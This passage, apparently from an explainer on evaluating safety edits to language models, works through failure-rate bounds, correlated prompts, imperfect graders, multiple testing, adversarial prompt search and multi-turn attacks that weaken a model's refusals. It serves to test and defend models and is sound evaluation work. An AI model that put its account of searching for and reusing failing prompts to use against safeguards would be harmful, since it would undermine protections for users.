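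$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If an edited model has no failures on 300 independent prompts, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This limit is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts. A 1% rate could still mean 10,000 failures in a million requests, and lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

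The prompts have to be independent. Using a slightly different formula, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen give an upper limit of 1.1% for the 360 answers without meaningless codes. But they warn that answers to the same prompt are not independent, and those 360 came from only six prompts. If a developer collects ten answers to each of 30 prompts, and answers to the same prompt always succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is only 30 and the limit rises to 9.5%.

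The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every failure. In the study by Khan and colleagues, a keyword search found only 57.5% of refusals. If the grader caught only that share of failures, the limit would rise from 1% to 1.7%.

Testing many edits on the same prompts also makes a misleading pass more likely. An edited model with a true failure rate of 1% passes all 300 prompts about 5% of the time. If a developer tries 20 such edits and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The developer should therefore choose the edit first and then test it on new prompts.

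The result of even a well-run test applies only to prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Attackers search for prompts that work rather than drawing them at random. If the edited model fails on one ordinary prompt in 10,000, it will pass the 300-prompt test 97% of the time, but an attacker who finds a failing prompt can reuse it and may succeed on almost every attempt. A developer can include known attacks in the test, but the result then applies to those kinds of attack, not to attacks found by searching against the edited model.

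Each message in a long conversation depends on the model's earlier answers, so a sample of opening prompts misses situations that arise later. If every turn had an independent 1% chance of failure, a 20-turn conversation would have an 18% chance of at least one failure. In practice, a persistent user can make failure more likely with each turn. Phi-3 Mini resisted multi-turn attacks much less well than single unsafe prompts, even with its refusal feature strongly amplified. To put an upper limit on the failure rate for conversations, a developer has to sample whole conversations and count each as one trial.

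Later use can differ from the test in other ways. People bring new kinds of requests, and the company may connect the model to new tools or train it further, which can change what the edit does. After such a change, the developer needs to test the edited model again on a fresh sample from the new use.
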